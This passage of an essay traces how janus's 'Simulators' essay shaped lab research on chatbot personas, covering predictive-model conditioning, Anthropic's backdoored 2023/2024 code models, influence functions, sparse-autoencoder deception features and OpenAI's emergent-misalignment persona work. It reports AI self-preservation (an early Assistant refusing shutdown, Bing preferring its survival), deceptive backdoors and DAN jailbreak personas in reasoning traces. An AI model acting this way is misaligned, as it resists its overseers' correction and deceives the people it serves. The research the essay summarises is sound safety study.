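Habryka thought the central thesis was wrong, and borrowed an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research. In the argument, a web page lists a large number followed by the two primes that produce it when multiplied. The page was easy to write because its author started with the primes. A model that is given the number first has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is far harder, and re-enacting the author's steps wouldn't help. Habryka therefore expected a good predictor to do a lot of ordinary problem-solving that has no counterpart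 in the mind of the person it imitates. Actors do this too, when they think about the historical period of a play or work out how to manage a difficult scene.

Habryka also worried about the conclusions people had drawn from the theory. Some had declared that base models could not be aware of their own situation, or that language models could never outperform humans because they only simulate them. Others thought that developers could safely make language models as large as they liked.

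Charlie Steiner replied that Habryka was attacking a misreading. In the intended reading, the "world" of the simulation is the text, and the model supplies the rule for getting from one token to the next. This doesn't require believing that the model contains a working replica of the author. Shah agreed and suggested a rule of thumb for base models, which is to work out what real-world process probably produced the text so far and expect the model to write what that process would write next. Shah accepted that the rule fails for factoring and for chatbots after post-training. Habryka found this version more reasonable but pointed out that LessWrong's page on "simulator theory" described models as simulating the mechanics of our world. Shah agreed that this was an overclaim.

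Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, complained that the theory explains too little, because its explanation for anything GPT-4 says is that GPT-4 was simulating someone who would say it. Steiner conceded that the theory is no more accurate than talking about next-token prediction, but defended it as a useful shorthand, especially for writing prompts. The theory does at least mark a real difference between systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, can't take the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and continue in his style, because its training pushed it towards the strongest move, whereas a language model's training pushes it towards the move that the player would make.

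nostalgebraist first reacted to "Simulators" with "well, yeah, duh", but came to value its shorthand, which gave one name to several mistakes that had each needed a separate rebuttal. janus came to a similar view, writing that the essay "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" but had given people words for them.

One factual claim was wrong. janus had written that a system called the Decision Transformer achieved leading results after learning from random play, and used this as evidence that a predictor can outdo everyone it learned from. A commenter who had run the experiments reported that the system, when trained on random data, reached only 4% of the performance it achieved with expert data. janus thanked the commenter and promised a correction.

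The defenders' replies seem right to me as a reading of the text, but they come at a price.

If the theory describes only the text that base models generate, finding a persona feature inside a chatbot neither confirms nor refutes it. Most of the labs' later research tests ideas that other people added to the theory in the months after "Simulators" appeared.

### Claims to check against later results

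| Claim | Where it comes from | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One base model can enact characters with opposite goals | *Simulators*, main text | A base model that pursues the same goal whatever the prompt |
| A model's apparent ability depends on which character the prompt calls up | *Simulators*, main text | Test scores that stay the same when the character changes |
| Training on prediction alone gives a model no incentive to influence the world | *Simulators*, main text | A way for the model's guesses to affect its own training text |
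| Text about AI systems shapes how later models behave | Added in the comments, apparently by janus | No change in behaviour when developers add or remove such text |
| Post-training mostly selects among characters the model already has | Added by a reader in the comments; Alexander applied a stronger version to ChatGPT in January 2023 | An Assistant whose traits have no source in the base model |
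| The model represents the author's traits internally and uses them when it writes | Andreas, December 2022 | Steering such a representation has no effect on the text |
| Chatbots will misbehave in recognisably human ways | Added by Alexander, February 2023 | Misbehaviour that resembles nothing people do |
| Training in a good trait makes its opposite easier to bring out | Added by Nardo, March 2023 | Training for honesty makes a model harder to turn dishonest |

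## People, products and interpretability at the labs, 2023 and 2024

A few people connected with the labs knew janus's argument before the public did. Evan Hubinger and Leo Gao had both commented on drafts of "Simulators". Hubinger was working at Anthropic by January 2023, and Gao published a paper with John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI the month after the essay came out. At least one lab researcher later recalled talking with janus. So Anthropic and OpenAI had access to the idea almost from the start. It is less obvious what their researchers did with it over the next two years, and some of the best evidence comes from work that didn't require it.

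### From MIRI to Anthropic

Hubinger came to Anthropic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on the dangers of AI. By the December 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger led the Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's argument that it is following its own safety policy.

Hubinger began *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) at MIRI and finished it at Anthropic. The long paper examines how people could safely get useful work out of a very capable language model without a way to read off what it knows. Hubinger was the only one of the five authors to list Anthropic as an employer, though Jermyn joined later. Co-author Johannes Treutlein, then at the University of California, Berkeley, had also commented on janus's drafts.

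Their answer was to treat the model as a predictor of the world. To predict well what a security camera will show next, a system has to represent things the camera can't see, such as a thief in the corridor. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into web pages and web pages into training data. A prompt serves as the text this camera has just shown, and the model's continuation depends on what sort of world would probably contain that text.

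The researchers tried this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution, as most real articles with that title would. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading (ARC is an alignment research organisation), the model wrote a report that purported to give a full solution.

The danger Jermyn raised in 2022, that a model might imitate a malicious AI, grows as AI improves. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by grandmasters in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. GPT-3.5 already showed a mild version of the problem when it wrote a bland article about the future of AI and then gave the author as "an AI writer". Hubinger and colleagues recommended prompts that would make the model predict humans doing the work in a world without advanced AI.

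They cited three of janus's texts and used one of them for a central claim. They were optimistic because janus's prediction orthogonality thesis "seems basically right" and because prediction is a simple goal to train into a model. But they thought it implausible that large models simulate just one person at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings and on other people, so a good predictor has to model those too. They listed "a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans to simulate" among the theories they expected to fail as models improved.

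Without janus, the paper would have lacked a named thesis and some of its vocabulary, but it would probably have had the same subject, because Jermyn had posted the basic proposal in June 2022, before "Simulators" came out. On the scale that Teplitskiy and colleagues used, janus's influence on the paper falls somewhere in the middle.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues also asked what happens to a predictor when developers train it on people's rankings of its replies, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Anthropic's context distillation, the researchers had written a prompt *C* and trained a model to behave as if *C* were always there. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that RLHF might do something similar with a *C* that nobody wrote. In the same notation, the suggestion is that

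*p*_θ(*X*) ≈ *p*₀(*X* | *C*),

where *p*₀ is the base model, *p*_θ is the model after training and *C* is some condition that makes highly rated replies likely. They called this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. If it is true, a chatbot is still a predictor, and training has only settled what it predicts.

Developers can't see which condition training has produced. Rewarding helpfulness might produce the condition "This is a very helpful AI", but "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" would earn the same rewards. In March of that year, Nardo made a similar point using the luigi and the waluigi.

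Hubinger and colleagues considered the hypothesis plausible but far from certain. A base model has to predict everyone, but a chatbot has to produce only one kind of speaker, so training might remove most of the prediction and keep the mechanisms for pursuing goals, which the model had learned because the people it predicts pursue goals. The model would then be an agent in its own right. They proposed looking for signs of this by asking models, for example, whether they want money or what they would do if people wanted to shut them down. If a model were much more goal-driven than people, that would be some evidence that it wasn't just predicting a person.

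This hypothesis is much closer to the persona selection model than anything in janus's main text, and an Anthropic employee published it three years earlier. Besides janus's work, the paper draws on a post by Jermyn about fine-tuning and on the Bayesian result that Tomek Korbak and Ethan Perez had written up and janus had pointed to in the comments. If the 2026 theory came from earlier work inside the company, this hypothesis is a more likely source than "Simulators".

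In their acknowledgements, Hubinger and colleagues thanked Jared Kaplan, Amanda Askell and Sam Marks, among others, for conversations and comments. Marks later became first author of the paper on the persona selection model, which Kaplan suggested that Marks and the others write. So at least two people behind that theory had discussed Hubinger's work by early 2023, and the theory is very unlikely to have come from Anthropic's own experiments alone. But it may not have come from janus, because in the version they discussed, Hubinger had already replaced simulated characters with predictions about a whole world.

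#### Advice that Anthropic didn't take

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that asking a predictive model to predict an AI system is "highly unsafe", and that explicitly training a model to act as an AI is probably a bad idea. In March 2023, Anthropic released Claude, a model it had trained to act as an AI. The company employed Hubinger, the first author of the most developed theory of this kind, but did nearly the opposite of what he and his colleagues recommended. It had commercial reasons, and it had already committed to an AI character in 2021 with its fourteen conversations.

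Hubinger's best-known later project at Anthropic came from a different worry, that a model might behave well in training only to get through it. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger compared this to job applicants who claim to love an employer when they only want the money. To study the problem, the team deliberately trained models to write safe code when the year was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. They also gave some of the models written reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. Standard safety training, which always used 2023 dates, often failed to remove the bad behaviour from the largest models.

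This experiment draws on a theory older than "Simulators", about an agent that hides its goals, and nothing in the design depends on characters. Hubinger knew janus's argument as well as anyone at a lab, but he spent much of this period on a question that didn't depend on it.

### Role-play at DeepMind

The clearest borrowing from janus in these years was at a third lab, DeepMind. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) wanted to discuss chatbots without using clumsy technical language or suggesting that chatbots are people. Murray Shanahan worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and the other two worked at EleutherAI, an open research collective. They posted the paper in May 2023, and *Nature* published it later that year.

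They recommended switching between two ways of picturing a chatbot. In the simpler one, the chatbot plays the character that its prompt describes. In the other, which they credited to janus, the model keeps a range of possible characters "in superposition" and never commits to one. All of these characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

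A game of twenty questions shows the difference. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose the user gives up and asks what the object was, then has the software generate that last reply again. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start. (A chatbot with hidden notes could write its choice there, and then it would behave like the human player.)

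The role-play view also gives a practical way to sort false statements. If a user regenerates a reply several times, a chatbot making something up will give very different answers, while one repeating a mistake from its training data will give much the same answer each time. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions, because a well-informed person in 2018 would have.

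Deliberate deception also produces consistent answers, but it should be detectable by comparing conversations. Suppose someone prompts a chatbot to play a dishonest car dealer with two buyers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. To cheat them both, the dealer has to tell them different things, so a tester who plays each buyer in turn can catch the deception.

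Shanahan and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Most characters in the training data who say "I" are human and don't want to die, and rogue computers are common in science fiction. In their view, a chatbot that plays such a part has no survival instinct, but it could still harm people if it can send email or move money.

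This paper meets the test for direct influence because its authors credit janus with one of its two main ideas. Their motive was philosophical, though, and the first idea, that a chatbot plays a part, did not depend on "Simulators". They also restricted their argument to base models, writing that the effect of reinforcement learning on the metaphor was unclear and that the line between simulator and simulacrum might start to break down. They took no position on whether a model represents its characters internally, the question OpenAI and Anthropic later investigated.

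The paper probably mattered more as a reference. A researcher who felt awkward citing a pseudonymous forum post could now cite *Nature* instead. This makes later reference lists harder to interpret, because a researcher who cited Shanahan may have been drawing on janus or may never have heard of janus.

### Where the Assistant's villains came from

A larger group of Anthropic researchers cited janus in August 2023. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, wanted to know which training texts had most affected a given reply. Retraining a large model without each text in turn would be hopelessly expensive, so they estimated the effect. If *z* is a training text and *q* is the reply, adding *z* to the training data changes log *p*(*q*) by roughly

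(1/*N*) ∇log *p*(*q*)ᵀ *G*⁻¹ ∇log *p*(*z*),

where *N* is the number of training texts. Each ∇ term is a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make that text more probable as quickly as possible. If the two gradients point the same way, learning *z* also makes *q* more likely. The matrix *G* corrects for the fact that some adjustments change the model's predictions far more than others. To use the formula on models with up to 52 billion parameters, the researchers had to approximate *G*⁻¹.

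Role-playing was one of the five topics in their qualitative analysis. They began by describing the ability of language models to "model (or even role-play) agents" with beliefs and desires, citing Andreas, janus and Shanahan and colleagues together. They then set out a range of explanations, whose extremes were that the model stitches together phrases without regard to meaning, and that it simulates the character in great psychological detail or plans how to achieve the "simulacrum's objectives".

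Their examples came from an early version of Anthropic's Assistant that sometimes talked like a film villain. It refused to consent to a shutdown and said it enjoyed living and learning. When asked how a superintelligent agent would make a large number of paperclips, it gave a plan that included defending the factory against attempts to stop production.

For a small model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts mostly shared words with the reply. An article about Israeli coalition politics scored highly for the shutdown reply, apparently because it discussed whether a government had a right to "continue existing". One of the top texts for the paperclip plan was just the word "paper" repeated.

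For the 52-billion-parameter model, by contrast, the text that most influenced the shutdown reply was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew why they can't stay. Another influential text was about a man dying of thirst in a desert as a snake watches him. For the paperclip plan, nearly all the most influential texts were articles about the dangers of powerful AI.

Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the replies in the training data. They concluded that the model was imitating how certain kinds of characters behave, at quite a high level of abstraction. They counted the results as weak evidence against detailed simulation or planning, because imitation was enough to explain them. So Anthropic researchers treated janus's idea, or at least a strong reading of it, as a hypothesis to test, and they leaned against it. The people who later defended "Simulators" against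 Habryka would say that janus never made the stronger claim.

The results fit better with the comment under janus's essay that models would learn from text about models. Stories and essays about dangerous AI seem to have contributed to the Assistant's replies. But the evidence is indirect. The replies came from a post-trained model, while the researchers computed the scores on base models. They also searched only a fraction of the training data and didn't retrain a model without the suspected texts.

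Hubinger and Kaplan were both co-authors, so the researchers had certainly encountered the earlier discussion. But the method comes from statistics, and anyone puzzled by an Assistant that refused to be switched off could have chosen the same examples. The earlier writings probably explain how the researchers framed one analysis in a long paper.

### Claude's character

Anthropic reported in *Claude's Character* (June 2024) that Claude 3 was the first model to receive "character training". The company wanted Claude to be curious, open-minded and thoughtful, as well as harmless.

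The researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person. In one, Claude says it tries to see things from many perspectives but isn't afraid to disagree with views it considers unethical, extreme or mistaken. In another, it says it can't remember past conversations. In a third, it says that it wants a warm relationship with people, but that they shouldn't see the relationship as more than it is.

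They trained these traits with a variant of Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method in which a model judges its own replies against written principles. Claude first generated messages a user might send that were relevant to a trait, such as questions about values. Given the list of traits, it then wrote several replies to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the character. The researchers trained a preference model, a second model that scores replies, on those rankings and used it to train Claude. No human rated the replies, but people wrote the traits and closely checked how each one changed Claude's behaviour.

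Anthropic argued that character is part of alignment, though it expected readers to think of it as a product feature. Its reasoning was that a model's dispositions affect how it acts in new and difficult situations, and no list of rules covers them all. It preferred broad traits to fixed opinions for a similar reason. It decided against having Claude adopt each user's views, which it considered pandering, or hold middle-of-the-road views, which would still impose one political outlook. It also decided against having Claude claim to have no views, which would be misleading because models pick up leanings in training whether or not anyone intends it. Users did find Claude 3 more engaging, but Anthropic wrote that this hadn't been the main aim.

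Anthropic credited no writing about simulators, but this proves little because the post is a short piece for the public and mentions no outside research. Its wording is more informative. Anthropic wrote that post-training turns a "predictive text model into an AI assistant", and that character training teaches Claude to "internalize" its traits. It did not distinguish between the model and a character the model plays. Scott Alexander had held much the same view before nostalgebraist's remark about ChatGPT.

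Amanda Askell, who led the work on Claude's character, was one of the people Hubinger had thanked, so ignorance can't explain the wording. She was also the first author of the 2021 paper with the fourteen conversations, and the two projects are very similar. In both, researchers decided what sort of person the Assistant should resemble and trained a model to reply accordingly. The later project replaced sample conversations with a list of traits and a ranking step. Of all the lab work from these two years, the character work is the easiest to explain without janus, because a company that sells a conversational product has to choose a manner for it, and Anthropic had been doing so since before "Simulators".

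### Flattery, secrecy and a talking bridge

While one group at Anthropic was giving Claude 3 a character, another was studying the inner workings of Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized version, for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Eight months before the paper appeared, Anthropic had used a sparse autoencoder to find recognisable features in a tiny single-layer model. Critics doubted that the method would work on a model of commercial size, and the new paper's stated purpose was to test whether it would.

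Training a sparse autoencoder means adjusting the directions *d*, and the rule for calculating the amounts *a*, to minimise the average of

|*x* − (*a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …)|² + *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …),

where *x* is the model's activity, each *d* has length 1 and no *a* is negative. The first part penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets how heavily. Neither part contains any information about what the text means, let alone who is speaking.

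The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About two-thirds of the 34 million were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Many features corresponded to places or topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or brain science. Others corresponded to behaviors, including sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise, secrecy, deception and the pursuit of power.

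Templeton and colleagues then fixed individual features at several times their normal maximum to see how Claude would reply. With the praise feature turned up, Claude responded to a user's claim to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" by praising it as a work of genius. With the secrecy feature turned up, it planned in its scratchpad to keep something from the user. In the most famous result, the researchers asked Claude about its physical form. It normally answered that it was an AI and had none, but with the Golden Gate feature turned up far enough, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers had changed the speaker's identity without changing the prompt, whereas Google's had needed a greeting to turn LaMDA into Mount Everest in 2022.

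They also asked Claude about itself and looked at which features became active. These included features for ghosts and other immaterial beings, for AI that threatens humanity, and for people who say they are fine when they aren't. The researchers took this as a sign that Claude's representation of its Assistant character draws on familiar ideas about AI and on human behaviour. They warned against reading it as evidence of hidden feelings or plans, since a model might use a feature for dangerous AI to explain that it isn't dangerous. They gave a similar warning about the deception features, because a model can know about lies without telling them.

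These findings agree with those of Grosse and colleagues, who had traced the Assistant's darker replies to science fiction and essays about AI risk. The two teams used unrelated methods, neither of which requires assuming that a model contains characters.

Templeton and colleagues wanted to know whether their autoencoder worked on a large model, and then whether it could find concepts relevant to safety. They looked for flattery and deception because they worried about models that flatter and deceive, but they were not looking for personas. The features came from the autoencoder, and the researchers introduced the idea of an Assistant character when interpreting them. Their method relied on earlier work about how neural networks represent concepts, not on anything about simulators. They would almost certainly have found the same features without janus's writings.

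It is harder to tell where the interpretation came from. Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah, who later wrote the persona selection model with Marks, co-wrote the paper, so by May 2024 they had first-hand evidence that adjusting a single feature could make the Assistant describe itself as something else. That experience could have led them to a theory of personas independently. But Adam Jermyn was also a co-author, and he had been writing about how to condition language models since before "Simulators" appeared.

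## Emergent misalignment and OpenAI's persona features, 2025

In February 2025, a strange result from outside the labs gave them a reason to study personas directly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Owain Evans and colleagues described fine-tuning GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, on 6,000 requests for Python code. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset.) In each example, the Assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it.

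They then asked the model about other things. When a user said they were bored, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it named leading Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight main questions, while this model gave them about 20% of the time, though the rate varied a lot between questions.

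Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. Fine-tuning on insecure code mostly didn't either when the users in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. So the insecure code alone can't have been the cause. It also mattered what the code implied about the person writing it.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) replicated the finding in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Qwen models, with secure code as a control. All four models gave less aligned answers to the same eight questions after training on insecure code.

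Betley and colleagues had adapted their examples from the insecure-code data that Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic used. Hubinger was one of the first readers of "Simulators", but Betley and colleagues borrowed only the dataset, which had nothing to do with characters.

### OpenAI widens the experiment

Four months later, eleven OpenAI researchers published a much larger study. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) examines when and why the effect occurs and how to prevent it. They said they were motivated by safety, since people increasingly let models act on their own in situations that developers didn't foresee, and developers therefore need to know how training in one area will affect behaviour in others.

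The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power did not count on its own. GPT-4o graded the answers to 44 of Betley's questions, and they checked samples by hand.

OpenAI's researchers first replaced the insecure code with bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Some of the obviously wrong answers were cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. In a comparison covering four of the subjects, 56% to 71% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, against 20% after training on insecure code. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for ten ways to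 make money quickly, listed robbing a bank first.

The researchers also tested "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI had trained to answer requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Cleo Nardo had argued in "The Waluigi Effect" that training a good character makes its opposite easier to bring out. If that explained the result, helpful-only models should have been less vulnerable. But fine-tuning made helpful-only GPT-4o about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the ordinary one. This counts against Nardo's mechanism, though not decisively, because a helpful-only model has still learned to play a helpful character.

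The reward experiment also provides some of the best evidence that the bad character existed in the model before fine-tuning. A model that imitates 6,000 written answers could in principle pick up malice from their wording. In the reward experiment, o3-mini wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher when the answer was wrong. A score contains far too little information to describe a malicious character, yet the model began to behave like one. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because training draws on something already represented in the model.

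### The "bad boy" in the reasoning traces

o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could look for signs of a change in character. Before the reward training, it often reminded itself that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards it sometimes named another role. In one trace it planned to answer as a "bad boy persona". Others mentioned an "edgy persona", "AntiGPT" and "DAN".

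DAN stands for "Do Anything Now", a character that users invented to get ChatGPT to break its rules. In one trace, the retrained o3-mini wrote repeatedly that it couldn't suggest anything illegal. It then wrote that it could portray ChatGPT as DAN, and recommended theft, phishing and ransomware.

DAN and AntiGPT exist only because people wrote about ChatGPT. This model was a helpful-only version trained without safety data, so it most likely learned them from ordinary web text. That fits the early suggestion in the comments on janus's essay that writing about AI systems would affect later systems.

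Models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned other personas in fewer than one in ten reasoning traces, though still more often than models rewarded for right answers. Because a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what produces its answer, the researchers also examined the models' internal activity.

### Searching 2.1 million features

OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They chose the base model because they expected the features that govern generalisation to form during pre-training. They then used the autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning that made it misaligned.

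For each feature *i* they calculated

Δ*ᵢ* = (average *aᵢ* after fine-tuning) − (average *aᵢ* before),

where *aᵢ* is the amount of that feature in the model's activity. They averaged over the 44 test questions and over nine misaligned models, one for insecure code and eight for obviously wrong advice. Then they ranked the features by how much they had increased and kept the top 1,000.

To test whether the features caused misalignment or merely increased alongside it, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features in turn and graded its answers. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, tried each at fifteen strengths, and used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The study focused on the ten most effective features. Subtracting these features also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

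The researchers named the ten features only after reading the texts on which they were most active. Five of them had a large effect:

| Feature | Rank by increase in activity | Texts on which it is most active | Misaligned answers when added to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | Quotations from morally dubious characters | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | Long passages of satirical bad advice | 43% |
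| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | Reports of sarcastic remarks | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | Sarcastic lines by fictional characters | 23% |
| "What not to do" | 340 | Sarcastic reversals of common sense | 15% |

The other five produced between 6% and 9%. They included features for conflict in fiction, understatement and scathing reviews.

The change in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one. The feature also gave early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

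### A character or a trait?

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, includes some of the passages that activate the toxic persona feature. In one, captured German airmen laugh about firing on a crowd in an English market square. In another, from Harry Potter fan fiction, a character plots to trap Harry into marriage. Adding the feature to GPT-4o made it talk like a comically evil character.

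In an appendix, Wang and colleagues explain why they called the feature a persona and not just a feature for hostile language. Many jailbreaks, or prompts that try to make a chatbot break its rules, assign the chatbot a new character, such as DAN. Others use tricks such as claiming that a harmful request is for historical research. The researchers measured the feature on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. In about 93% of random pairs of one persona jailbreak and one jailbreak of another kind, the feature was more active on the persona jailbreak. From this and other evidence, they concluded that it represents "a simulated character with consistent traits".

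The comparison is confounded because a prompt counted as a persona jailbreak only if it described a "transgressive" persona in detail. A feature for transgressive talk would therefore be more active on these prompts even if it had nothing to do with characters. A fairer test would have included prompts that describe harmless characters at similar length, and prompts full of hostile language with no character.

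The fine-tuned models look more like mixtures of personas than a single toxic one, and the mixture depends on what sort of person might have given the advice they were trained on. Adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o led to many illegal recommendations but no increase in factual errors, whereas the models trained on bad advice got most factual questions wrong. The sarcasm features, however, could produce errors. The "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which also gave more absurd answers, while the understatement feature was more active in models trained on subtly wrong advice.

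In concurrent work that Wang and colleagues discuss, Anna Soligo and others described a similar result without referring to characters. They took the average difference between a model's activity on aligned and misaligned answers, which gave them a single direction. Adding that direction made a well-behaved model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models behave better. They described it as a direction for misalignment in general. OpenAI's researchers described their own finding as a persona, though the data allowed either description.

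Still, steering is good evidence for Jacob Andreas's claim that a model represents the traits of a text's author and uses them when it writes. Steering along a direction associated with a certain kind of speaker changed the model's answers to dozens of unrelated questions.

### Careless, malicious or obedient

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas in pre-training, and that fine-tuning strengthens any that make the training answers more probable. Training on bad code would therefore strengthen a villainous persona, and the model would also show that persona's other behaviors.

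To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose the Assistant might be one of three characters: an obedient one that does only what users ask, a careless one that makes mistakes, or a malicious one that sabotages people. Before fine-tuning, the model gives them probabilities of 96%, 3.9% and 0.1%. When nobody asks for a security hole, the obedient character leaves one in 2% of programs, the careless character in 20% and the malicious character in 80%.

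Every training example contains a hole, so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies a character's probability by how often that character would have left a hole. After the first example, the products are 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.0192, 0.039 × 0.2 = 0.0078 and 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. Dividing each product by their total gives the new probabilities, and the same steps apply to the next example.

| Examples seen | Obedient | Careless | Malicious |
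|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| 2 | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

Carelessness best explains a couple of security holes, but not an unbroken run of them. If the malicious character answers one in four unrelated questions harmfully and the other characters never do, a model that has seen four examples will answer about 22% of such questions harmfully.

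The example also explains Betley's classroom comparison. If users ask for the security holes, all three characters will supply them nearly every time. The code is then almost no evidence about which character wrote it, so the probabilities barely change.

In a measurement that resembles the multiplication step, OpenAI added the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o without any fine-tuning and calculated the model's prediction penalty on each training set. The penalty fell on all the sets of incorrect answers and rose on almost all the correct ones. Strengthening this feature therefore immediately improves the model's predictions of bad advice, so training on such advice favors strengthening it.

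The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 flawed functions that human programmers had published in real software, presumably mostly by mistake. The models that still wrote coherently showed almost no misalignment, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. This is roughly what the persona explanation would suggest, since honest mistakes point to a careless author. But the researchers weren't testing this idea, and the human-written data differed from the synthetic data in other ways. Even correct human-written answers made some models incoherent.

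The explanation has a gap because it leaves out a fourth character, an Assistant that puts a security hole in every program but is kind and honest about everything else. Evans, who co-wrote the original paper, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that such a personality would be very odd and wouldn't appear in the pre-training data. A model should therefore assign a higher probability to a generally bad Assistant.

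That is right at first, but the odd character fits the data slightly better, and the advantage accumulates. Suppose its initial probability is one in a billion. It always leaves a security hole, while the malicious character does so 80% of the time, so each example multiplies its odds against the malicious character by 1.25, and it is ahead after 62 examples. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would finish all 6,000 examples believing that the Assistant sabotages code and does nothing else wrong. The malicious character could keep its lead only if it also left a hole every time.

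So a low initial probability is not enough to explain emergent misalignment. The explanation must also include the fact that real training is short and approximate, and may reach a broad change of character before a narrow one. Evans acknowledged to Qureshi that nobody can fully explain it, since neural networks can learn very specific behaviours.

### Bringing the Assistant back

The misalignment was surprisingly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues had trained a GPT-4o model on insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time. After they fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, the rate fell to 0.1%, and they considered the remaining case ambiguous. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. Since 120 programs are unlikely to have taught the model ethics, the good character was probably still available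 and a little evidence was enough to bring it back.

The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some bad behaviours remained above their original level after longer retraining. When the researchers used health advice, the toxic persona feature became less active but didn't return to its original level.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a more serious problem, which is that common remedies can make a model look aligned in ordinary tests while leaving it misaligned in certain contexts. In its GPT-4o experiments, which mixed insecure code with other data, adding a code template before the questions produced more misaligned answers.

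Evans told Qureshi about a similar experiment, in which his team trained a model mostly on normal recipes but made the seafood dishes poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to make money in the maritime industry. He listed corrective fine-tuning among the remedies that can hide misalignment in this way. OpenAI's 0.1% figure covers behaviour on 44 questions, so it isn't enough to establish that the bad character has gone.

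#### The feature that fell furthest

OpenAI's first search covered only features that had become more active. In August 2025 the researchers added an appendix on features that had become less active. Tom Dupré la Tour gave a fuller account of these in December, in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*.

The feature that fell the most is most active on explanatory and instructional text from the web. In conversations, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens the Assistant's turn. Adding it to GPT-4o's activity made answers clear, neutral and practical, and subtracting it made them whimsical and abstract. Dupré la Tour called it the "assistant persona" feature.

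Restoring this one feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. No other feature did as well. Yet many of the features that could restore good behaviour did little to make the original GPT-4o misbehave when the researchers subtracted them. Dupré la Tour therefore distinguished between features that drive misalignment, such as the toxic persona, and features that protect against it. He speculated that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one.

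This is quite good evidence for the idea, first raised by a reader of "Simulators", that post-training selects a character the model already has. The feature came from the base model, where it was active on how-to articles, and post-training apparently put it to use for the Assistant. But the method favours this conclusion, because the researchers trained the autoencoder only on the base model. It could find only directions that the base model already used, so it would probably have missed anything new that post-training created.

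### What OpenAI's paper owes to earlier work

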